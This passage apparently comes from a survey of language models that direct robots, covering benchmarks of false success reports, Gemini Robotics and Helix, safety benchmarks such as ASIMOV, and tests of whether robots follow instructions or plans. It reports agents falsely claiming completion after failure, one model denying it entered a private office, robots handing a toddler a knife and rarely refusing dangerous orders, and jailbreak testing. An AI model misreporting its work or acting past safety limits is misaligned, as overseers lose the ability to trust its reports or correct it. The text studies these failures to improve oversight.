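Recent benchmarks compare the system's final report with the actual outcome. Most run in simulation, and their language models typically direct ready-made motions or write code instead of calling separately trained policies. Even so, these benchmarks test much stronger models for the weakness that SayCan had.

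In *RUIBench*, Claude Code falsely claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. An overseer who sees only the claims needs to know what share of them are false, which was 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex. This share rises as the robot fails more often. On a real arm, Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of episodes across five tasks. If it claimed completion after every success and after 82.1% of failures, about 56% of its claims would be false. In one real trial, its program placed three dominoes without checking their spacing, and it then declared the task complete.

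*CodeActionBench* gives a more favourable picture of one of the same systems, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex. The table shows how the failed attempts ended:

| System | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

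The missing claims came from attempts that ran out of time or tool calls. Without those attempts, both Opus systems claimed success in 48% of failures and Astra in 18%, still far below the 70.9% for Codex in *RUIBench*. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how the agent ends an attempt. In *CodeActionBench*, the agent fills in a field for success or failure, while in *RUIBench* it must declare completion or give up. Filling in a field may make failure easier to admit, though neither benchmark tested this. A false-claim rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another.

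A system can succeed more often and yet become less likely to tell its overseer when it fails. When Claude Code could write short programs instead of ordering one action at a time, its success rate in part of *RUIBench* rose from 57.8% to 75.6%. The share of failures that it reported as successes also rose, from 71.1% to 86.4%. False claims of success still fell from about 30% to 21% of all episodes, because there were fewer failures.

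*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates reaching a goal from reporting it. Many false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. The model may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to stop, but the test cannot distinguish these causes. The opposite error also occurs. The model InternVL3.5-38B failed to report success in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, mostly because it kept moving around.

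Checking individual actions, as Inner Monologue does, has helped only a little with these newer systems. In *RUIBench*, automatic checks of grasps and placements agreed with human judgements 88.6% of the time. When the system used these checks to retry failed actions, the agents still claimed to have completed the task in 75.0% of failed episodes, and only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. Improving a check for one specific error can work better. In *ATLAS* (2026), an agent revised its test of whether a real robot had picked something up. On 103 further attempts, including 72 in which the robot had picked up nothing, the new test falsely reported success two-thirds less often.

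Having a second model judge the whole task also looks promising. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims. If it never rejected a true claim, using it as a filter would cut the share of false claims from 26.0% to just under 10%. But some failures are nearly invisible to the cameras. A 2 cm error in folding a T-shirt covers only about eight pixels in the main camera's view, so a reliable check would need a closer camera or another kind of sensor.

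## Gemini Robotics and Helix: directing a robot by words or by vectors

SayCan's language model could only choose among skill names that engineers had written for it. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, the directing model, ER (for "embodied reasoning"), writes instructions in its own words, and a VLA turns them into movement. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 and ER 2 in July 2026 and added Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable VLA. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, also has a slower model that interprets and a faster one that moves the robot. But the slower model sends the faster one a vector of numbers, so a person has no instruction to read.

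### Moving a watering can

ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, with extra training data about physical tasks. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), ER 2 accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short command that another program carries out. The VLA is one such tool, and others can include a navigation program or Google Search. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of looking up local recycling rules before a robot sorts rubbish.

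Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid, Apollo 2, that receives the request to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The VLA controls the whole body as the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts it in the bin. In a longer job, ER 2 would give many orders of this kind. If the user had asked for the whole room to be tidied, the watering can might pass through the system like this:

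| Stage | What passes on | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | Speech or text goes to ER 2, along with live video | "Tidy the room" |
| ER 2 chooses a step | A tool call goes to the VLA | "Put the watering can in the green bin" |
| The VLA moves the robot | Motor commands go to the joints | Only numbers |
| ER 2 checks the result | Video goes back to ER 2 | Whether ER 2 counts the step as finished |

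The second row is the most useful to an overseer because the instruction exists before the robot moves, so a person or a program can block a bad one. An overseer can also easily test the instruction's effect by changing "green" to "red" and seeing where the can ends up. But the instruction leaves out the speed, the grip and the route, which the VLA works out from its camera images. An overseer therefore can't tell from the instruction alone whether the robot will walk around a child or into one.

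Some versions produce more text. The VLA in version 1.5 wrote out its thinking before it moved, and Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it could divide a long task into shorter segments. In a laundry example from Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI*, ER 1.5 writes the steps and the VLA then considers how to approach each one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* says the newest version can explain its approach while it acts. Such an explanation may be accurate, but it needs the same tests as any other narrator's. The instruction in the tool call deserves more attention because the VLA receives it, even though the VLA may not follow it.

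The two parts are easy to separate. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 can direct any VLA. They tested it with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation and a person operating a robot by remote control, and it did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three. The test with a human operator helps locate faults. If a skilled person follows the instructions and the task still fails, the instructions are probably at fault. If the person succeeds with instructions that the VLA fails to carry out, the VLA probably lacks the skill.

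If a company joins ER 2 to another maker's VLA, the two models may not have been trained together, and ER 2 may then send instructions for movements that the VLA cannot perform.

### When is a step finished?

Language models that direct robots often report success after failing, so it matters how well ER 2 follows what the robot is doing. In one of Hansen and Xu's tests, the model assigns each frame of a video to one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than the competing models they tested. Even a correct answer may not show whether the robot should move on to the next task, because the top level includes both a task that is 80% complete and one that is finished.

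In a second test, the model must identify the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for many household jobs, but a robot pouring coffee at 50 ml a second would pour 48 ml too much if it stopped 0.96 seconds late. ER 2 also judges success from video, while earlier versions used still images, so it has a better chance of catching a spill or a slip mid-movement.

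The same model gives the instruction and checks the result. If ER 2 misidentifies a blue bin as the green one, it may direct the can to the wrong bin and then classify the task as successful.

### Layers of safety

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides the company's safeguards into semantic, physical and operational. It compares them to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes but a hazard rarely gets through them all.

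Semantic safety depends on understanding what a request or a scene means. In an example for version 1.5, the model processes a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk, and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. Physical safety relies on older robotics methods. pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of a 2025 Ars Technica article, mentions collision avoidance and limits on force.

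A force limit in the robot's controller applies regardless of what ER 2 writes, and it can stop an arm from crushing someone. But it would still allow the arm to hand a toddler a knife, since that movement can be slow, gentle and free of collisions, and only the semantic layer can detect the danger.

Stopping for people uses both kinds of safeguard. ER 2 watches for people and calls a tool that halts the robot. Hansen and Xu found that it stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's guidance for version 1.5 nevertheless warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card for ER 2 tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the advertising for version 2.5, which calls the system's response to everyday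 commands ideal for "volatile, hazardous environments".

One reason for the warnings is delay. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, sets five rules that a program can check from the robot's logs:

- The robot stops when it loses its camera.
- It moves at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person is within 1 metre.
- It stops when a person is within 0.5 metres.
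- It starts to sit down within 10 seconds of its battery falling below 15%, and then rejects further movement commands.
- It never moves to a position outside its workspace.

The benchmark records whether the system complied and how far. If someone within a metre of the robot asks it to move at 80% of its maximum speed, it can slow to 30%, refuse to move, slow only to 50%, or go at 80% as asked. Slowing only to 50% is the easiest failure to miss in a conversation, because the robot did slow down, but its logged speed is still too high.

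For the camera rule, the benchmark allows half a second for messages to travel to a language model in the cloud and back. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 cm in that time, so someone who was a metre away when the exchange began could be 25 cm from the robot when the order to stop arrives. According to the benchmark, a deterministic monitor (a simple program that applies a fixed rule) would stop the robot at once. Fixed distance limits therefore belong in such a monitor, and the language model is more useful for hazards that no simple rule describes.

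Safety layers protect people best when they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss 5% of dangerous situations, together they miss only 0.25%. But when ER 2 judges the task and also watches for people, both checks depend on one model's interpretation of one set of images. Both could miss a child hidden behind a box. The force limit would still work, because it doesn't depend on recognising the child.

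### What the ASIMOV benchmarks ask

Google DeepMind tests the semantic layer with the ASIMOV family of benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which introduced the first, argues that robotics researchers had concentrated on collisions and other hazards close to the robot. Meanwhile, developers were handing control of robots to models that could hallucinate and that users could trick.

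Each example in one part of the first ASIMOV consists of an image, some context and an instruction. According to TensorFlow's *asimov_multimodal_auto_val*, the developers altered real images from a robotics dataset to include something undesirable, and generated instructions that might or might not be acceptable. For example, they might add a bottle of bleach to a picture of a kitchen table and generate an instruction to fill the glass beside it.

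*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* presents the second version, which starts from written accounts of injuries and limits on what a robot may do. The researchers used generative models to turn these into realistic images and videos of a safe scene becoming unsafe. The tested model has to perceive the risk, reason about it and decide when to intervene. This method produces many dangerous scenes without putting anyone in danger. However, the hazard may be easier to spot in a generated video than in a real kitchen, because the video was made to show it.

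ASIMOV-Agentic, which arrived with Gemini Robotics 2, comes closer to the director's actual job. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it tests:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- intervening, for example with a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the VLA away from tasks that are impossible or out of distribution
- asking a person for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

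In the watering can example, ER 2 might have to notice that the full can is too heavy for the robot, or ask which of two green bins the user means. The third ability matters most for a director joined to an unfamiliar VLA.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released on 10 November 2026 and covers jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, one attempt in 200 would succeed, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A robot should therefore also limit repeated attempts.

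### From a described hazard to a moving arm

A model that correctly judges a described hazard has passed only one stage of avoiding it. With a real robot, the director must notice the hazard, judge it correctly, give the right order, and have the policy carry out that order in time. The chance of avoiding the hazard is

P(avoid) = P(notice) × P(judge) × P(order) × P(carry out)

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. With invented values of 80%, 99%, 95% and 90%, the result is about 68%. A test that describes the hazard in words measures mainly the second value. Raising that value to 100% would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

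Noticing risks may well be the weakest stage. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested models on household tasks in which risks arise along the way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for taking precautions in advance rose from 30.3% to 62.9% when the prompt told it to reason about safety, but models completed fewer tasks when given such reminders. The models could generally follow safety goals that were spelled out for them, and their main problem was recognising risks without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, but newer models have a similar weakness.

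Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues wrote six everyday scenarios and used them to compare five recent Claude models in text and in simulation (*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, December 2026). The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they only read about the situations, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, a failure that a text-only test would have missed almost completely.

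Misunderstanding the scene does not explain every failure. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. An overseer relying on the robot's account would have been misled. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates do not predict how often failures would occur in a home. The gap between the text and simulation results is still strong evidence against approving a robot on written tests alone.

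Models also often fail to refuse openly dangerous orders. RoboHarm, a benchmark from September 2026, put GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 in control of real pairs of robot arms and gave them five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, while all other combinations of model and task produced only two refusals. The count doesn't measure how much harm the arms could have done, since a model can accept an order and then fail to carry it out. But it does show that a model's refusal of one dangerous task is poor evidence that it will refuse another.

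Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. EconoTimes reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96% success rate picking and packing parts in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. A failed pick in a factory usually does little harm, but the same success rate would be unacceptable for handing medicines to patients.

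### Helix sends numbers

Figure announced Helix in February 2025. Its vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters, interprets the camera images and the user's request seven to nine times a second. The model sends a vector to a much smaller network, which sends commands to the humanoid's upper body 200 times a second, so each vector influences 20 to 30 commands before the next one arrives.

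Figure trained Helix's two networks together, using errors in the robot's movements to adjust both, so Helix is less of a composite system than ER 2 paired with another maker's VLA. Training of this kind fills the vector with whatever helps the smaller, faster network imitate the demonstrations, whether or not it corresponds to a word. That may include the target object, the angle of approach, or some feature of the scene that no engineer thought of.

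If Helix moved the watering can, the overseer could read the user's request and watch the robot, but could not read any step in between. Suppose the robot reached for a vase instead. With ER 2, the tool call would show whether the director had specified the wrong object or the VLA had failed to follow a correct instruction. With Helix, the overseer could not tell which part had failed.

### Why engineers use vectors

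*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that words are too coarse for controlling movement. If a robot takes 20 seconds to put a can in a bin and its joints receive 50 commands a second, one sentence has to cover 1,000 commands, so it is only weakly connected to the movement needed at any given moment. Language also expresses exact shapes, distances and forces poorly. A vector can contain these details, and the controller can use it without converting it to text and back.

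Their system is a single VLA that reasons in vectors before it acts. It works in four steps:

1. From the images and the instruction, the model generates several vectors, which the researchers call continuous thoughts. Each can depend on the earlier ones.
2. An encoder turns the thoughts into codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into a form that the model can use.
3. The model generates the coming movements in chunks, using the same decoded thoughts throughout.
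4. During training, a second copy of the model receives the same codes and must use them to predict the correct movements.

The last step is meant to ensure that the thoughts are useful to more than the model that wrote them. To generate movements, the model learns to remove random noise. Training mixes the demonstrated movement a with noise ε in a proportion set by t, between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)a + tε

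The model has to predict the difference u_t = ε − a, from which it can recover the movement, since a = x_t − t u_t. If the demonstrated movement is 0.2, the noise is 1.0 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6 gives 0.2 again. The penalty for the second copy is

L_verify = E[‖v(o, x, x_t, t; τ̂) − u_t‖²]

Here v is the second copy's prediction, o is the observation, x is the instruction and τ̂ is the set of thoughts as the second copy decodes them.

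The check that Wu and colleagues call self-verification involves no person and verifies much less than an overseer would want. The second copy receives the observation and the instruction as well as the thoughts, so it could predict many movements correctly even if the thoughts contained nothing useful, though the researchers did remove some routes by which individual chunks could bypass the thoughts. The second copy is also a running average of the first, so the two can share a code that no other model can decode.

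The method improves average success rates on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes one aspect of a familiar task at a time. The table compares it with π0.5, which plans in words.

| What changed | π0.5 | Continuous Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Position of objects | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| The task itself | 24.8% | 37.1% |
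| Average | 58.0% | 64.0% |

The gains come when the robot has to aim its movements somewhere new, as one would expect if vectors carry spatial detail well. On two real robots, success at subtasks rose by 40.4% and 26.3% compared with π0.5. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of using vectors instead of words.

The success rate of about 95% with reworded instructions in the table may not reflect good understanding of language. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy can score well on this test by replaying almost the same movements and largely ignoring the wording. When the task itself changed, both models failed most of the time. A person who reads a clear instruction may therefore still be unable to predict what the robot will do.

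### What oversight loses

The largest loss in replacing words with vectors is the chance to check an order before the robot carries it out. A filter can reject the written order "bring the knife to the child", and ASIMOV-Agentic can test whether ER 2 refuses to send it. To reject the same order sent as a vector, a filter would first need a reliable way to tell which vectors make the robot do this. Faults are also harder to find, because a human operator can't stand in for the controller and follow a list of numbers. A vector works only with a controller that has learned to use it, so an overseer can't try the same director with a different VLA.

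Engineers can recover some of this information. Wu and colleagues studied their system's continuous thoughts by comparing pairs of instructions that started from the same scene, with five runs of each, so that differences between the vectors would reflect the task and not the surroundings. An overseer could use such a comparison to recognise vectors for familiar tasks, though a new vector might resemble none of them. A decoder could turn each vector into a sentence, but the sentence might describe information that the controller does not use, as with the plain decoders in the Causal Self-Talk experiments.

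An intervention test can show whether the vector determines the robot's target, without anyone having to interpret the vector. The tester records the vector from a run in which the robot fetched a cup, then inserts it into a run where the user asked for the watering can, with both objects in view. If the robot reaches for the cup, the vector determines the target. If it still takes the can, the controller is getting the target from somewhere else, such as its own copy of the instruction.

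Builders could also have the language model send the control policy both a sentence that names the task and a vector that specifies the details of the movement. An overseer could then block a dangerous sentence, and the robot would keep most of the precision that vectors allow. The risk is that the vector also comes to determine the task, so that the sentence has no effect. A tester can check for this by keeping the sentence fixed and swapping in a vector from a different task. Overseers can safely rely on the sentence only if the robot still goes for the object named in it.

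## Does the robot carry out its own plan? Instruction tests, waypoint plans and SEAL

Many VLAs complete familiar tasks nearly every time, but keep doing the same task when researchers change or delete the instruction. A model's own plans can be just as ineffective. In one system that plans a series of arm positions, success on long tasks did not change when researchers set every planned position to the arm's current one. Engineers can train the part of the system that controls movement to rely more on the plan. Alternatively, the SEAL method predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and picks one whose predicted outcome matches the plan.

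### Succeeding without an instruction

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Its four main suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with tiny differences in where the objects start. Good models succeed more than 95% of the time.

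*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. This could mean that the model understands language well or that it hardly uses the instructions.

When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. Success fell almost to zero when they instead named a different object in the same scene, because the robot usually carried on with the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

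A model can succeed without an instruction when the scene alone shows which task to do. In three of the suites, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the camera image is enough, but all ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene. A policy with perfect motor skills and no access to language could therefore score up to 100% on those three suites and about 10% on Goal, for an average of 77.5%.

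*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a single command such as "do something" replaced every instruction. A modified version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still succeeded in 96.2% of Object tasks, 79.0% of Spatial tasks and 69.4% of Long tasks, but in only 5.4% of Goal tasks. Rewording the instructions produces a similar pattern. In the final version of Fei and colleagues' benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 99.0% of the reworded instructions in the Object suite and 53.2% in the Goal suite.

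A high average score on LIBERO is therefore good evidence that a robot can perform the movements, but weak evidence that it will follow instructions. Developers still report such scores. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent model succeeded 83.86% of the time with reworded instructions, but cautions that the results do not show that the model understands all variations in language.

### Instructions that call for a different action

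A better test changes what the robot ought to do. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for the unchanged LIBERO scenes. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to move. When the instruction changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove, the robot failed in all 260 attempts.

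*LIBERO-PRO* makes similar changes, and its first results looked even worse. Zhou and colleagues reported success rates near zero when the task changed, and showed models making almost the same movements for nonsense words as for a real instruction.

Some of these results were wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the released test program took the instruction from a file name, which still contained the original wording. In the changed tasks, the robot received the old instruction but was scored against the new one, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. In the rewording test, the robot never received the new wording, so its high scores don't show that it can handle rewording. If the demonstration with nonsense words used the same program, its results are invalid too. The benchmark's maintainers have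 acknowledged the fault.

Chen and colleagues corrected the program and tested π0.5 again, with 500 attempts for each figure:

| Suite | Original task | Reworded instruction | Objects in swapped positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

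The corrected scores are still poor, though higher than the near-zero ones. The changed tasks were possible, since a simple program that read the new instruction and had the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11%. Other papers' *LIBERO-PRO* scores for reworded instructions and changed tasks, including those in the earlier comparison between π0.5 and Continuous Reasoning, are hard to interpret without knowing which version of the benchmark's program produced them.

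### The wrong routine, done well

Chen and colleagues classified 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks to see what the robot does when it fails. It repeated the original task in 200 attempts, performed another task it had been trained on in 59, and combined parts of familiar tasks in 5. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 101, and failed without doing anything recognisable in only 16.

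The 59 attempts at other trained tasks show that the robot does not ignore language entirely. Most of them were in the Goal suite, where the scene never changes, so the new words must have affected which task the robot performed. Chen and colleagues suggest that an instruction cues a familiar routine and the robot then uses the camera images to adjust the details.

In a further test, researchers kept the instruction the same, put a different object where the named one usually stood, and moved it 10 cm. In all nine attempts, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. An overseer watching the smooth, accurate grasp might easily assume the robot had understood the request.

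Instructions are also a poor way to stop such a robot from acting. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 can switch to a new object when the instruction clearly names one, but often grasps something even when the instruction has no valid target. If someone asks for a sponge and there is none, the robot may pick up another object instead of asking what to do. Users therefore cannot rely on wording alone to keep the robot away from a fragile or dangerous object nearby.

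A model can learn this behaviour from its training data. If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" uses nearly the same movement, the model can connect the sentence with the movement without learning what a plate is. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Chen and colleagues instead collected demonstrations in which one instruction required different movements in different scenes. With 400 demonstrations on a real arm, a model trained the usual way succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions, and a model trained their way succeeded in 35.

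The improvement covers only what the new demonstrations vary. In simulation, the robot wrongly delivered a bowl to its original destination in 29 of 30 attempts without similar training and in 3 of 30 with it. But with or without that training, the robot picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every training instruction in that suite had mentioned a bowl. Good results with destinations may not carry over to objects, so an overseer who needs the robot to distinguish a cup from a knife should test that distinction.

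### A plan made of arm positions

A plan can be much more specific than an instruction. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 so that its vision-language part plans a series of waypoints and a smaller action network carries them out. The two parts come from the same model, and the researchers fine-tuned them together.

Each waypoint consists of a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and a duration. A duration of zero marks the end of the plan. In LIBERO, the robot receives 20 commands a second, and an invented plan for picking up a can might look like this once a program has converted its codes:

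| Waypoint | Target | Gripper | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cm forward | Open | 12 steps (0.6 s) |
| 2 | 10 cm down | Closed | 8 steps (0.4 s) |
| 3 | 20 cm up | Closed | 10 steps (0.5 s) |
| End | – | – | 0 |

An overseer can see from this plan where and how fast the robot is meant to move, which a sentence about the can would not show. The first movement covers 30 cm in 0.6 seconds, an average of 0.5 metres a second. A program could reject that waypoint if the speed limit near people were lower, or if the target lay outside the robot's workspace.

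The plan also doesn't name objects, so a person would have to compare the positions with the camera image to see that the arm is about to pick up a knife. It doesn't specify the path between waypoints, which the action network chooses, and Xie and colleagues note that the format does not guarantee a collision-free path. On their real robot, which has two arms, the targets are 14 joint angles, so a person would need software to convert them into positions.

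The later waypoints are also provisional on the real robot. The robot requests a new plan as soon as it completes the first waypoint, because the scene changes faster than it can finish a whole plan. A safety check therefore has to run on every new plan, and an approved plan is weak evidence of where the arm will be several waypoints later.

### Does moving a waypoint move the arm?

All of these checks assume that the arm follows the waypoints. The action network may not need them, since it also receives information from the camera images and the instruction. To measure how much the network uses the waypoints, Xie and colleagues change one and compare the effect with the ordinary variation in the robot's movements. The network generates each movement from random noise, so its commands differ slightly from run to run even when nothing else has changed.

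Their sensitivity measure is

S(δ) = med ‖π_L(q + δ; ε) − π_L(q; ε)‖ / med ‖π_L(q; ε′) − π_L(q; ε)‖

Here π_L is the action network, q is the target position, δ is the change to the target, and ε and ε′ are two samples of noise. The top line changes only the target and the bottom line changes only the noise, while the images, the instruction and everything else stay fixed. Each difference is an average over the commands in one segment of movement, and "med" is the median over all the segments tested.

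Suppose new noise typically changes the commands by 0.10. If a new target changes them by 0.03, S is 0.03/0.10, or 30%. If it changes them by 0.20, S is 200%, meaning a new target changes the commands twice as much as new noise typically does.

In the basic system, new noise changed the commands by 0.118. When Xie and colleagues erased each target by setting it to the arm's position at the start of the segment, the commands changed by only 0.6% of that amount, or about 0.0007. Replacing the main camera image changed them by 281% of that amount, and replacing the instruction changed them by 158%. Adding four steps to the duration changed them by 19% of that amount, so the action network did make some use of the timing.

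Tiny changes in each command could still matter if they all pushed the arm in the same direction, which a test on whole tasks would show. The researchers erased every target position throughout 500 attempts at the Long suite but kept the durations and gripper commands. The success rate was 91.0% both with and without the targets. An overseer reading the erased plans would have expected the arm to stay still, but the robot completed the tasks as often as before.

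### Making the waypoints matter

To make the action network more sensitive to the target, Xie and colleagues fed the target into every layer. Sensitivity rose from 0.6% to 348%, but the robot performed much worse, with success falling to 15%. The network's response to a changed camera image also fell to 27% of its original level.

The cause was a shortcut the network learned in training. In a demonstration, the distance to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements the network has to predict. If the waypoint is 10 cm away and the duration is ten steps, the network can predict 1 cm per step without using the image. This works in training because the waypoint comes from the demonstration. In use, the planner's waypoint may be slightly off, and a network that uses the camera too little cannot correct the error. A robot can therefore follow its plan closely and still fail at its task,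 so a high sensitivity score means little without the success rate.

The fix, normalized goal modulation, still sends the target to every layer but limits its influence in three ways. This extra signal is present only in the early stages of removing noise from a movement, which set the movement's rough direction. During training, the researchers also add random errors to the target, so the network has to check it against the images. They hide the target altogether in 15% of training examples.

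| System | Sensitivity to target | Success on Long suite | Loss of success when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Target fed to every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The improved robot succeeds more often and does use its waypoints. But it still completes 88.8% of tasks, down from 96.2%, when every target tells the arm to stay still. Erasing the target also changes the robot's commands less than half as much as new noise does. Someone who replaces a dangerous waypoint with a safe one therefore cannot count on the arm to follow it. If a waypoint fails a safety check, the program should stop the motors directly.

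Xie and colleagues also made planning faster by having the model produce a whole waypoint at a time instead of a single number. On the real robot, this cut the time to write a plan from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds and raised the share of time the arms were moving from 29% to 66%. Faster planning makes the scene less likely to change before the robot moves. The faster planner can also mark the end of a plan, which the slower one never did in tests, but it marked only 164 of 270 true endings and marked 30 endings where there were none.

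The evidence that the waypoints matter comes only from simulation. On the real robot, the slow, fast and improved systems succeeded in 48, 46 and 51 of 60 trials. These results are too close to rank the systems, and the trials did not measure whether the arms followed the plan. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### A correct plan and the wrong movement

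In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of π0 that writes a plan and then acts on it. Training adjusted the model's text and movements together. The text lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the current step, such as "pick up the soup". The model itself determines when to stop acting and write again.

In one set of familiar tasks, the robot's written plans were always correct, but it completed only 92% of the tasks. Checking the plans would not have revealed the failures, most of which came from the robot's movements. For example, the robot might write that it would pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese, or reach for the soup and miss.

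Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. They mean behavioural faithfulness, which is the kind that matters most to a person standing next to the robot.

SEAL checks it before committing to a movement. For each step of the plan, it does the following:

1. The model writes the step, for example "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten different sequences of movements for that step, starting from different random noise.
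3. Ten copies of the simulator run these sequences to predict how each will end.
4. As each sequence finishes, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, receives the first image of the task, the final images from two cameras and the text of the step. It answers whether the step has been achieved.
5. The robot uses the first sequence that passes.

GPT-4o compares each outcome with the text of the plan, so SEAL also makes the robot's actions depend on that text, even if the model's own training does not. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o should reject the sequences that pick up the soup. The robot would then pick up the butter, if at least one of the ten sequences did so.

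### What the check gains

Wu and colleagues trained the model on three datasets. With SEAL, it completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. The table compares the same model with and without SEAL. Every row except the first uses the largest training dataset.

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, smallest training set | 92% | 96% |
| Familiar tasks, largest training set | 89% | 97% |
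| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

With a new camera angle and background, SEAL beat the next best method, the ordinary π0 without written plans, by more than 17 points. π0 succeeded 28% of the time, and the robot still failed more than half the time with SEAL. SEAL can only choose from the ten movements that the model proposes, and after such a large change, all of them may be bad. For the same reason, SEAL did not help the model trained on the least data with new combinations of steps. That model succeeded 18% of the time without SEAL and 16% with it.

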